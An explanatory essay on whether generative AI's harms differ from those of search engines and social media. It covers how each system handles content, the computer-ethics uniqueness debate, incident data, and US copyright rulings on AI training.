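# Are the harms of generative AI new? Copyright, data poisoning, bias, manipulation and liability compared with the earlier web and social media

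## How the web, social networks and language models handle content

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Its best-known form is the language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Critics accuse the companies behind them of copying work without permission, repeating planted falsehoods, spreading prejudice, swaying opinion and escaping responsibility for what they publish. Search engines and social networks faced versions of all these complaints earlier. Whether the harms are new depends a good deal on what each kind of system does with a piece of writing.

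Search engines and social networks are intermediaries, meaning that they carry or point to material made by others. Legislators designed platform law for such services, assuming that the material had a human author outside the service and that the service could remove its copy. Under notice and takedown, for instance, a host avoids liability if it removes unlawful material once someone has reported it.

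An invented newspaper article shows how far those assumptions hold. A reporter at the *Harwick Courier* writes that the council has closed a footbridge because an inspector found rusted bolts, and she names a firm as the one that maintained it. A week later the paper learns that it named the wrong firm and corrects the page. The wrongly named firm will want to know who wrote the words people are seeing and whether there is a separate copy that someone could delete. Readers who see several sources, rather than a single answer, can notice when the sources disagree.

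### The article in a search engine

The web has no central list of its pages, so a search engine first has to find the article. Google's guide for site owners divides the work into crawling, indexing and serving. Google's crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, discover new addresses mostly by following links from pages they have already visited, here from the *Courier*'s front page to the new story. The *Courier* can also submit a list of its pages. The crawler then downloads the text, images and video. The *Courier* can forbid this in a file called robots.txt, and the crawler may be unable to access a page that requires a login.

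Indexing comes next. Google's software analyses the text, title and pictures, and may store what it extracts in the index, a database that runs on thousands of computers. Google does not promise to index any given page, but it says the database lets it sort through hundreds of billions of pages and other items. If three other newspapers have reprinted the story, the software groups the near-identical pages and picks the most representative one to show.

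When a resident types "Harwick footbridge closed", the search engine looks up matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops, for example, gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google says it doesn't accept payment for a higher rank in these results, which are separate from advertisements.

The resident sees a list of pages, each with a headline, a short extract and a link. The reporter wrote the words about the footbridge, and Google chose where to put them. For years, Google has also shown an extract from a single page in a box above the list. Single prominent answers are therefore older than generative AI, although the words in that box still come from somebody's page.

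The article now exists in at least two places, on the *Courier*'s own site and in Google's index. Once the paper corrects its page, Google updates the index after its crawler next visits. The *Courier* can also take the page down, or use a tag to tell search engines not to index it. The wrongly named firm can complain to the article's author and cite the page's address.

### The article in a social network

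Suppose a resident now posts the article on Facebook, with a comment that the council had known about the bolts for years. Facebook hosts the post, meaning it stores the comment and the link on its own servers and delivers them to other people. Most users follow more accounts than they have time to read, so a recommender, a program that selects and orders posts for each person, determines who sees the post.

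According to Meta, Facebook's owner, the system gathers every recent post from the user's friends, Groups and followed Pages, except those flagged as breaking the rules. More than 100 prediction models then use thousands of signals, such as how long the user tends to watch videos or how often she interacts with a particular friend, to estimate how likely she is to comment, share, click or find the post worth her time. Meta also surveys users about whether posts are worth their time. The system combines these estimates into a relevance score and sorts the posts by that score. It then adds advertisements and posts from other sources. These sources can include Pages and groups that the user does not follow, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. The company gives less detail about the signals it uses to push problematic posts down, to make the system harder to abuse.

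The arithmetic is easier to see at X, formerly Twitter. Its engineers released the code for its main feed in January 2026, as the trade site PPC Land reported. In the documentation, updated that May, X (2026) gives the formula

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action),

where the actions include liking, replying, reposting and watching a video. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. With invented numbers, let a like count 1, a reply 5 and a report −20. A sober post of the *Courier* story has a 10% chance of a like from some user, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, and scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. A furious post about a cover-up, with chances of 6%, 6% and 0.4%, scores 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.28. The furious post ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and more would report it. The real weights may produce a different order, but any system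 of this kind orders posts by predicted reactions, and nothing in the formula measures whether a post is true.

People still write the content: the reporter wrote the article, the resident wrote the comment, and the network set the order. Each post is a separate item that its author or the network can delete, and X filters deleted posts out of the feed before users see it. Deletion is often incomplete, because other users may have taken screenshots or written their own posts, and somebody has to find each of those. Users see many items from many accounts, but the recommender picks them, so two neighbours in Harwick may see quite different descriptions of the same bridge.

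### The article in a language model

A developer who wants to train a language model also starts by collecting text, often with crawlers much like a search engine's. The *Courier* article may end up in the collection, among a very large number of other documents. A search engine keeps a record that leads back to the page, whereas the developer uses the page to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold whatever the model has learned, of which a large model has many billions.

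Training works by prediction. Software cuts the text into words and word fragments, and the model computes a probability for every candidate that might come next. Say that it has received "the inspector found rusted" and gives "bolts" a probability of 0.02. The next word in the article is in fact "bolts", and the training program computes a penalty of −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. It then works out, for each weight, which small change would have made the penalty lower, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. If the probability later rises to 0.2, the penalty falls to about 1.6. Over a whole text the quantity that training tries to reduce is the average of

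−ln p(next word | all the words before it).

Training a model to predict what comes next across an enormous amount of text teaches it grammar, facts, writing styles and a fair amount of what people call reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Training on an article makes many tiny changes to numbers that thousands of other documents have also changed, rather than filing the article under its title.

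After this stage, a model mostly just continues text. Given "Why did Harwick close its footbridge?", it might produce four more questions, since questions often come in lists. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some examples show a question followed by a helpful reply. In another common method, people or other models compare several replies to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This further training builds the developer's choices about tone, caution and what to refuse into the model's weights.

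To answer a question, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. It usually picks with some randomness, so two people who ask the same question can get different wording and occasionally different factual claims.

No person wrote the resulting sentence. The reporter influenced it, as did many other writers, the people who prepared the fine-tuning examples and the user who asked the question. The reply may name the wrong firm because the *Courier* once did. It may also name a firm that no newspaper ever connected with the bridge, because that firm's name was a probable next word. In that case, the firm will find no human author of the claim.

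Deletion is also harder. The developer can delete the copy of the article in its training data, and may already have done so. The law firm Cline Williams, in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions the case in which a developer discards the data after training. But deleting the copy doesn't change the model's weights. These usually contain no passage that an engineer could find and remove, although models do reproduce some texts nearly word for word, which is called memorisation. A developer can train a new model without the article, fine-tune the existing one away from a particular claim, or filter its output. Training a new model is expensive, and the other two methods may fail when a question is rephrased. The *Courier*'s correction has no effect on a model whose training ended before the newspaper published it.

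The user of a language model sees one answer, which may cite no source. A model that works from its weights alone has no reliable record of which documents contributed to a given sentence.

### Fetching the live page

Many chatbots no longer rely on the model's weights alone. They also use retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and adds their text to the model's input. The model then predicts its reply from the question and this text together, without any change to its weights.

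Google Search has two such features. AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a conversational version of search. Both may use what Google calls query fan-out, in which the model issues several related searches at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention, while one about the footbridge might lead to searches for the inspection, the maintenance firm and the reopening date. Google says its models look for more supporting pages while they generate the response.

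The fetched material comes from the existing search system. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page can appear as a supporting link only if it is in the search index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. DemandSphere, which sells search analytics, interprets Google's guidance to mean that there is no separate index for AI.

Retrieval therefore restores some of what is lost in training, because the answer can again draw on a page with an author and an address, and the user gets links to check. Once the *Courier*'s correction is in the index, the next answer can use it. But the model still composes the sentences, and it can misread a correct page or mix its contents with an older version of the story stored in the model's weights. Removing the page from the index stops the software from fetching it there but doesn't change the weights. When a chatbot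 names the wrong firm, it can take some work to find out whether the error came from retrieval or from the weights.

### Where the systems had merged by late 2026

By the end of 2026, the footbridge story could pass through all of these systems on one screen. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described the two features and traditional search as becoming one product. AI Overviews had passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), and AI Mode had more than a billion.

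Monthly user counts can overstate how much people use a service, since one visit is enough to count. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in October, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb, although the number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. Search results still include a list of links, but people may use it less when an AI summary is present. EconoTimes cites a Pew Research Center study that found lower click rates on conventional results when a summary appeared, though it did not establish that the summary was the cause. Pichai says that the AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Both can be true, because the total number of clicks can be very large while the rate per search falls.

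Chatbots have moved into social and video services too. According to Pichai, more than 140 million people in June 2026 used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about individual videos. Meta has built its Meta AI chatbot into Instagram and Facebook, and in July it added an image generator, Muse Image, to Instagram and WhatsApp. The News International's *Meta brings AI image generator to Instagram, WhatsApp* (2026) reports that users can base new images on pictures from public Instagram accounts. Recommenders now share parts with chatbots as well. X ranks its feed with a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by the AI company xAI, and the adapted model predicts likes and replies instead of words.

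Social media feeds carry a growing amount of AI-generated material, much of it cheap, mass-produced "slop." In October, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the company was trying to combat the replication of AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*). On December 2, Instagram and Facebook announced that users must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. According to Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, the platforms will limit the reach of posts that lack the required label and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly omit it. Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce these rules effectively.

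Those rules would apply if an account posted a generated picture of the Harwick footbridge lying in the river. Meta would have a copy on its servers and could remove it like any other post. If the user had made the picture with Muse Image, Meta would also have supplied the program that generated it.

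## What would make a harm new, and who says these harms are

The firm in Harwick loses customers whether people find its name through a search engine, a social network or a language model. The systems plainly differ, but it is less clear that the harm does too. Philosophers have debated this kind of question since the 1970s, first about computers themselves, and many current positions on generative AI have a forerunner in that debate.

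### The argument over computers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, the argument began at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics there, noticed in 1976 that moral problems often changed when computers were involved. He proposed a new field for problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". His colleague Deborah Johnson agreed that computers gave old problems a new twist, but did not think they created new ones.

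Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he used the term "policy vacuum" for situations in which computers let people do things for which there are no rules, or only inadequate ones. Often a conceptual muddle underlies the vacuum. Before legislators can protect a computer program, for instance, they have to decide whether it is an expression of an idea, which copyright covers, or a process, which patents cover. Moor did not think that every case involving a computer created a policy vacuum. A burglar who steals an office computer has broken a clear rule, and it is incidental that the stolen object is a computer.

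Moor and Maner both discussed a programmer who steals tiny sums from a bank's customers, but they judged the case differently. In Moor's version, the programmer collects the fractions of a cent left over when the bank rounds off interest. Moor called this ordinary stealing, which mattered to computer ethics because it is so hard to detect. In Maner's essay *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, first published in 1996, the programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts, so in a year he makes $6,000 and no customer loses more than six cents. Maner concluded that computers had made possible a kind of stealing in which nobody loses anything they care about.

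Under Maner's test, a problem is unique to computing if computers are essential to it, it exploits some unique property of theirs, and it would not have arisen without them, at least in its present form. He applied the test by looking for an earlier machine that raised the same problem and from which people could carry over their moral intuitions. He argued that software copying has no such precedent, because a thief who copies a program gets a perfect version and leaves the owner's intact, whereas photocopies get worse each time they are copied. When no analogy works, people have to develop new principles.

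How much this proves depends on how close an analogy has to be. Maner rejected the comparison between a computer counter that overflows and a car's odometer that rolls back to zero, because the car keeps running but the computer system may stop. By a standard that strict, many machines would raise unique problems. Someone may also find a better analogy later.

Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, suggested a middle way, that computers produce new species of old moral issues. Privacy, property and harm remain the categories, but a case can have features that make the old rules hard to apply. She also separated possibilities that computers create from those they only enhance. A shop could always have recorded every sale at great expense, and computers made this effortless. Before computers, nobody could disrupt thousands of lives by launching a virus from one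 keyboard. Johnson thought lawyers couldn't simply extend existing rules to the new cases, because they first had to decide what the new thing was, and that decision settled much of the moral question.

Later critics found that people meant different things by "unique". Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, distinguished four claims:

- Some acts involving computers do not fit existing moral concepts, such as "permissible" and "obligatory".
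- Existing ethical theories cannot settle some problems, even for a perfectly intelligent observer.
- People lack the analogies that would show them how existing theories apply.
- Computers have moral properties that no other non-living artefact has.

Himma rejected the first almost at once and attributed the third to Maner. The third is the most useful for generative AI, because it concerns whether people can still reason from earlier cases. Herman Tavani, who wrote a textbook on the ethics of technology, pointed out that the argument has a gap, because a technology can be unique without raising any unique ethical issue (summarised in McKinlay, 2017, *Introduction to Cyberethics*). McKinlay discusses an adult who used a false identity on the social network MySpace to bully a girl, who later killed herself. One can still say that "bullying is bullying", even though the site made the abuse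 easier and the abuser harder to identify.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar debate in the 1990s. Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) that the internet did not need its own field of law. He compared it to horses. Courts decide many cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses, racing and veterinary care, but he thought a course that collected these cases would teach students little. Students would do better to learn the general law of property, contract and injury and then apply it to horses. Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers understood the new technology well enough to write good special rules.

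Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999) that law is one of four things that constrain behaviour. The others are social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the way the physical world or a piece of software is built. A child who tries to buy pornography in a shop has trouble hiding his age, and the rule against selling it to him relies on that. The law and the reason for it were the same online, but the law had worked partly because sellers could see their customers, and people running websites in the 1990s could not. Legislators could respond by changing the law or by requiring a change in the software.

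The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Courts have applied ordinary contract and fraud law to a great deal of online business, much as Easterbrook would have wanted. But the US Congress also wrote special rules for intermediaries, including notice and takedown for copyright in 1998. Those rules depend on the host having a copy it can remove. Lessig's reply suggests asking which facts an existing rule depends on and whether they still hold for generative AI.

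### Three ways a harm can be new

This history gives three classes of harm, defined by comparison with search engines and social networks. An amplified harm is the same injury caused by the same mechanism as before, but cheaper, faster or more widespread. A new mechanism causes a familiar injury in a new way, so old remedies may not apply to it. A new injury is a kind of damage with no counterpart on the earlier web.

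A rival of the firm that the *Courier* wrongly named might ask a language model for 500 different posts blaming the firm for the rusted bolts, then put them on Facebook under false names. Before language models, he might have written ten himself. This is an amplified harm. A person still chose to lie, and Facebook can still delete each post.

Now suppose that nobody has published anything about the firm, but a chatbot names it anyway. The firm suffers the same loss of reputation, but the mechanism is new because there is no author to sue and no page to report.

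A new injury is harder to construct. One might arise if the council's press office, the *Courier*'s reporters and most residents all came to rely on the same model. Its small mistakes would enter council minutes and news articles, developers would train later models on those documents, and eventually nobody in Harwick could establish who maintained the bridge. The town would have lost a reliable common record, which is a broader harm than damage to one firm's reputation. But rumours and copied errors damaged the public record before generative AI, so a sceptic would call this an amplified harm too.

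The sceptic's reply raises the question of when a difference in scale becomes a difference in kind. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick give the example of looking up someone you have just met. People could always ask around, but with a computer they can learn so much more that the act changes character. One reason is that the effort required can protect people as well as a law does. When looking into a stranger's past took days, few people did it and there was little need for a rule. Once it takes seconds, that protection is gone, even though the steps are familiar.

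Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose the *Courier*'s letters editor can read 40 letters a day. If the number she receives rises from 10 to 30, she has more work. If it rises to 3,000, most of them generated, their combined volume forces her to close the letters page or pick letters unread, and residents who wrote their own lose their outlet. Greater scale therefore matters most when it defeats a defence that depended on the harmful act being slow or expensive. Otherwise, a harm can grow a great deal and remain the same kind of harm.

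How much harm a model adds is a separate question. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the harm that a model makes possible beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already allow. They developed the concept for models whose weights anyone can download. An analyst first specifies the threat, then estimates how much of it exists without the model and how well current defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of an increase, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states any assumptions. If local firms lost 100 customers a year to fake reviews before language models and 130 afterwards, and nothing else changed, the marginal harm is 30 customers a year. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of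 misuse.

A harm can be large on this measure without being new, as when fraud by a familiar method doubles. If a chatbot invents an accusation that only one person reads, the mechanism is new but the damage may be slight. Policymakers need to know both how large a harm is and whether its mechanism is new, because size affects how urgent the harm is and the mechanism affects which remedies could work.

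### The case that the harms are old

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, put this view bluntly in *Generative AI’s Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023): "While generative AI may be new, its harms are not." Many of EPIC's examples support this. Americans reported $2.3 billion in fraud losses in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and people have used commercial software to swap faces in photographs since the 1990s. Generated voices and images make these abuses easier and more convincing.

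The sentence has a narrower basis than it first appears. Fergusson and colleagues support it by saying that scholars had been warning about large AI models for years, which makes the harms older than ChatGPT but not necessarily as old as search engines. They also report that a chatbot listed a law professor among scholars who had sexually harassed someone, although nobody had made such an allegation. Damage to reputation is an old injury, but in this case it came about in a new way.

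Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, instead compare the companies' incentives. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (Schneier on Security, 2024), they identify five attributes through which social media harmed society, and find all five in AI. Advertising rewards companies for keeping people's attention, and it encourages surveillance, because knowing users in detail makes advertisements more valuable. Virality favours outrageous material, which AI can now produce in bulk. Lock-in makes a service hard to leave, and monopolisation leaves users with few alternatives.

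The comparison works well as a warning about business models, and less well as evidence that the mechanisms are the same. For example, people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but they might stay with an AI assistant because it has learned their habits or because they have come to regard it as a friend. A rule that made social networks exchange messages with one another would not help someone locked in to an assistant in this way. In a later essay, *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) write that none of the choices AI presents are "really new". They discuss political choices about privacy law, taxes, the enforcement of existing rules and which products to use, and these can be old even where a harm arises in a new way.

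In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, the communication researcher Ruth Appel (2024) compares 21 features of generative AI and social media and finds that they share 12 and differ on nine. For example, both personalise what users see, moderate content and hide how they reach their decisions. A chatbot usually gives one output and acts as the user's conversation partner, whereas a social network connects users to each other and serves endless content. Appel concludes that, for regulation, the differences are mostly of degree.

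Her conclusion is persuasive about how companies decide what content to allow, which is her main subject. Facebook and the makers of chatbots have faced similar accusations of political bias, and outside audits could help in both cases. But her tally counts all 21 features equally and leaves out who writes the content, the difference that matters most to the firm in Harwick. Appel acknowledges that the two media may differ on liability and copyright, which were legally uncertain when she wrote.

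She also noted that most social media companies relied on advertising for revenue, while prominent AI companies had so far leaned towards subscriptions. That difference has since narrowed. Microsoft had already put advertisements in its Bing chatbot in 2023, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in ChatGPT with American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI said the advertisements would be labelled, appear below the answers and not influence them. Anthropic said in February that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising.

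Sanders and Schneier predicted in 2024 that AI companies would come under pressure to put advertisements in conversations. Their main fear was that users would not be able to tell whether a chatbot recommended a product on its merits or because the manufacturer had paid. A labelled advertisement below the answer more closely resembles what search engines have shown for years. If payment affected the answer itself, the nearest precedent would be a newspaper article that an advertiser had secretly paid for, except that each reader would get a separate version and outsiders would have trouble checking them.

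The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2024) that the main danger is the belief that AI is revolutionary, which he says its developers promote. He treats search engines, social networks and chatbots as successive stages of one development, in which a few global companies use algorithms and large amounts of data to shape what people know. They bypass local editors and can reinforce what people already believe. Abiri argues that if legislators treat AI as wholly new, they will concentrate on measurable risks and repeat the mistakes that left earlier platforms unregulated for decades. He considers the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, better suited than the AI Act to AI's role as a medium.

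Abiri's classification of chatbots as a medium is a choice of the kind Johnson described. It draws attention to power over public debate, where the continuity is strong, whereas treating a chatbot as an author or a product would draw attention to the sentence it wrote about the firm. One chatbot can raise both problems, so a regulator who accepts Abiri's account of public debate may still need a different rule for invented accusations.

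### The case that some harms are new

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, makes one of the clearest arguments that generative AI creates a new type of harm, which they call careless speech. Language models produce confident, helpful-sounding answers that contain small errors, misleading references and one-sided summaries. No one intends to deceive, and most of the errors are too minor to complain about or even notice. Wachter and colleagues argue that over time these errors could degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform, damaging science, education and democratic debate.

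The strongest version of the argument is that existing remedies don't cover careless speech. Defamation law requires an identifiable victim, disinformation measures target people who intend to mislead, and takedown rules require an item to remove. A subtly wrong summary of a medical study may involve none of these, even if a million people receive some version of it. Different human writers make different mistakes, but if a few models answer most questions, the same mistake may reach nearly everyone. Appel adds that auditors have more trouble finding faults in a system whose output varies from one attempt to the next.

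Google's autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search, is a partial precedent from the earlier web. It led to a defamation case in Germany that Wachter and colleagues themselves draw on. Software was therefore putting damaging words together before ChatGPT, although only in phrases of a few words that drew on other people's searches. Retrieval also weakens the argument somewhat, because it gives users pages to check, though this only helps if they open them.

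The claim that the mechanism is new holds up fairly well against these objections, but it is harder to show that the injury is new. Wachter and colleagues argue from how the models work and from gaps in European law, and it would take years of measurement to find out whether shared knowledge deteriorates. Others see the conversation itself as the new element, because a chatbot can adapt its arguments to the person it is talking to. Researchers have tested this possibility in persuasion experiments.

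### What recorded incidents add

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues examined harms that had already occurred. They took reports from two public databases of AI incidents and kept the 499 in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers classified each one by who suffered, what the harm was and what caused it. An incident could have several causes, so the counts by cause overlap.

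| Stage at which the cause arose | Occurrences | Most frequent cause at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Uses that the developer had not anticipated (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

Malicious use contributed to about two in five incidents, and much of it involved deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio of a person. Criminals impersonated executives to obtain money, and others made pornographic pictures of people without their consent. Hallucination contributed to about one in nine incidents. Some incidents resulted from both a machine error and a human one, as when lawyers gave courts false chatbot output without checking it.

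On these figures, the largest group of reported harms seem to be mostly older harms amplified, in which a person sets out to deceive or humiliate someone and a better tool makes it easier. The increase still matters, particularly for forged pornography, which once took time and skill to make. The increase in political falsehoods may be smaller if the main obstacle is distributing them rather than making them, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue from their study of election deepfakes. The hallucination cases are more likely to involve a new mechanism.

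Li and colleagues conclude that generative AI has changed the pattern of harm. Most of the incidents they studied hurt people who had not used the system, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most victims were users. But this compares generative AI with other AI, such as software that scores or classifies people, rather than with social media. Social media also hurt people who never used it, including people defamed there by strangers.

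Only one of the 41 harms in their classification was missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. They call it overburdening ecosystems, and their main example is magazines that stopped accepting online submissions after receiving too many poor machine-written ones. This is a real example of the problem with the *Courier*'s letters page. Email spam is a forerunner, but much of it is easy to recognise and filter, while an editor may have to read a generated story for some time before she can reject it.

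The counts measure what people reported, which may differ a good deal from what happened. Deepfakes of famous people make news, while companies have little reason to publicise faults they find in their own products. When a report left the outcome unclear, the researchers assumed the worst plausible one. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly rarely appear in them. The decline in shared knowledge that Wachter and colleagues fear would be gradual, so its absence from the 499 incidents is very weak evidence that it isn't happening.

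## Copying works to train a model

A developer has to copy the *Courier*'s article to train a language model on it, just as Google had to copy it to index it. American copyright law generally reserves copying to the author or whoever has bought the rights. Search companies and AI developers both rely on an exception called fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. Lawyers in the AI cases argue largely by comparison with two earlier episodes, file sharing and Google Books.

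### Napster, Grokster and Google Books

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers. The company ran a central index of who had which songs but stored none itself. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that the users were infringing copyright, since they took whole songs and used them just as a buyer would. It found Napster liable too, because the company knew about the copying, helped with it and could have blocked it. Grokster's software worked without a central index, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the company could still be liable, because anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows.

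Google also copied whole works, and it won in court. From 2004 it scanned more than 20 million library books, many of them still in copyright, without asking the authors. Anyone could search the text, but a search showed at most three snippets of a copyrighted book, each about an eighth of a page. To stop people assembling a book from repeated searches, Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. Researchers working for the authors spent weeks trying and recovered no more than 16% of a book.

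Judge Pierre Leval wrote the appeals court's opinion in 2015. He had himself introduced the word "transformative" to this area of law in an article of 1990. A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character and does not merely take the original's place. Leval went through the four factors in turn:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Leval found Google's purpose highly transformative, because a search tells people which books mention a subject, whereas the books themselves are for reading. Google's profit motive did not outweigh this.
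2. The nature of the copied work. Fiction gets stronger protection than factual writing. Leval gave this factor little weight.
3. The amount copied. Google took everything, but a full-text search requires the full text, and Google showed the public very little of it.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. Snippets made a poor substitute for a book, so Leval thought the harm would be small.

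Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. For example, a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find "1921" in a snippet and no longer need the book. Leval held that this loss did not count, because the student had taken a historical fact and copyright does not protect facts. His reasoning matters a good deal for AI summaries, which mostly supply facts in new words.

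AI developers argue that training is the next case in this line, because they copy whole works in private to build something with a different purpose. Rightsholders cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision in response. It concerned Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith and which his foundation later licensed to a magazine. The Court found that this use had the same purpose as the photograph, to illustrate articles about Prince, even if Warhol had added a new meaning. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues in a brief against OpenAI that the decision significantly undermines the older rulings AI companies rely on.

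### Bartz and the pirated library

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors had sued the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

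Judge William Alsup considered each act of copying separately, which Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called "a somewhat nuanced path". He ruled that training was fair use and very transformative, comparing the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and he said the case would have been different if they had. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, which the company meant to keep indefinitely, whether or not it trained on a given book.

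That left Anthropic facing a trial on damages. An American court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the usual minimum is $750. For 482,000 books, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of the titles, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

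Anthropic's settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, but it pays only for the downloading, because Judge Alsup had allowed the training. Taking a whole book from a pirate site to avoid buying it resembles what Napster's users did with songs, and the law that applied to them covered Anthropic without much difficulty. This part of the dispute is an amplified harm in which a company did the downloading.

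### Kadrey and market dilution

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Chhabria's reason was market dilution. A model trained on novels can quickly produce an enormous number of new ones. Even if none of them copies a sentence, they compete with the originals for readers, and he thought this counted as harm under the fourth factor.

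Suppose readers buy 10,000 romance novels a month, 100 from each of 100 human authors. Somebody then adds 900 generated titles, which take 30% of those sales. The human authors now sell an average of 70 copies each, while a typical generated title sells three or four. If no generated book resembles any of theirs, the human authors have no ordinary infringement claim against the publisher of the generated books. They can only object to the copying done to train the model.

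Alsup had rejected a similar argument, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because no child can produce nearly as many books as a model can. He expected the effect to vary with the kind of writing, and thought that famous novelists might hardly notice it, while someone who could have become the next Agatha Christie might never find readers.

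The authors lost because they barely argued dilution and offered almost no evidence of it. They argued mainly that Llama could repeat their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria found that Llama could reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the books, and rejected the claim about fees as circular. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both June decisions depended heavily on the records before the judges. Another group of authors with better evidence could do better before Chhabria.

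### Ross and the Westlaw headnotes

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much smaller system, a legal search engine built by Ross Intelligence. It took a question in plain language and returned passages from judgments, but did not generate text. Ross's rival was Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, and each headnote links to the passage it summarises.

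Ross had about ten million judgments, which anyone may use, but it also needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. It hired a contractor, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The memo writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the passage they marked "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's own expert identified a batch of 2,830 headnotes that the questions closely resembled. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the federal district court in Delaware, compared them one by one and found that for 2,243 no reasonable juror could deny the copying. In February 2025 he also rejected the fair use defence, reversing his earlier view.

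The Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision on September 29, 2026. At the hearing in June, Ross's lawyer had said that the lower court's ruling called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026). But in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the matter as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about a company that had copied from a competitor. The court applied general law to a new technology, the approach Easterbrook recommended with his example of the horse.

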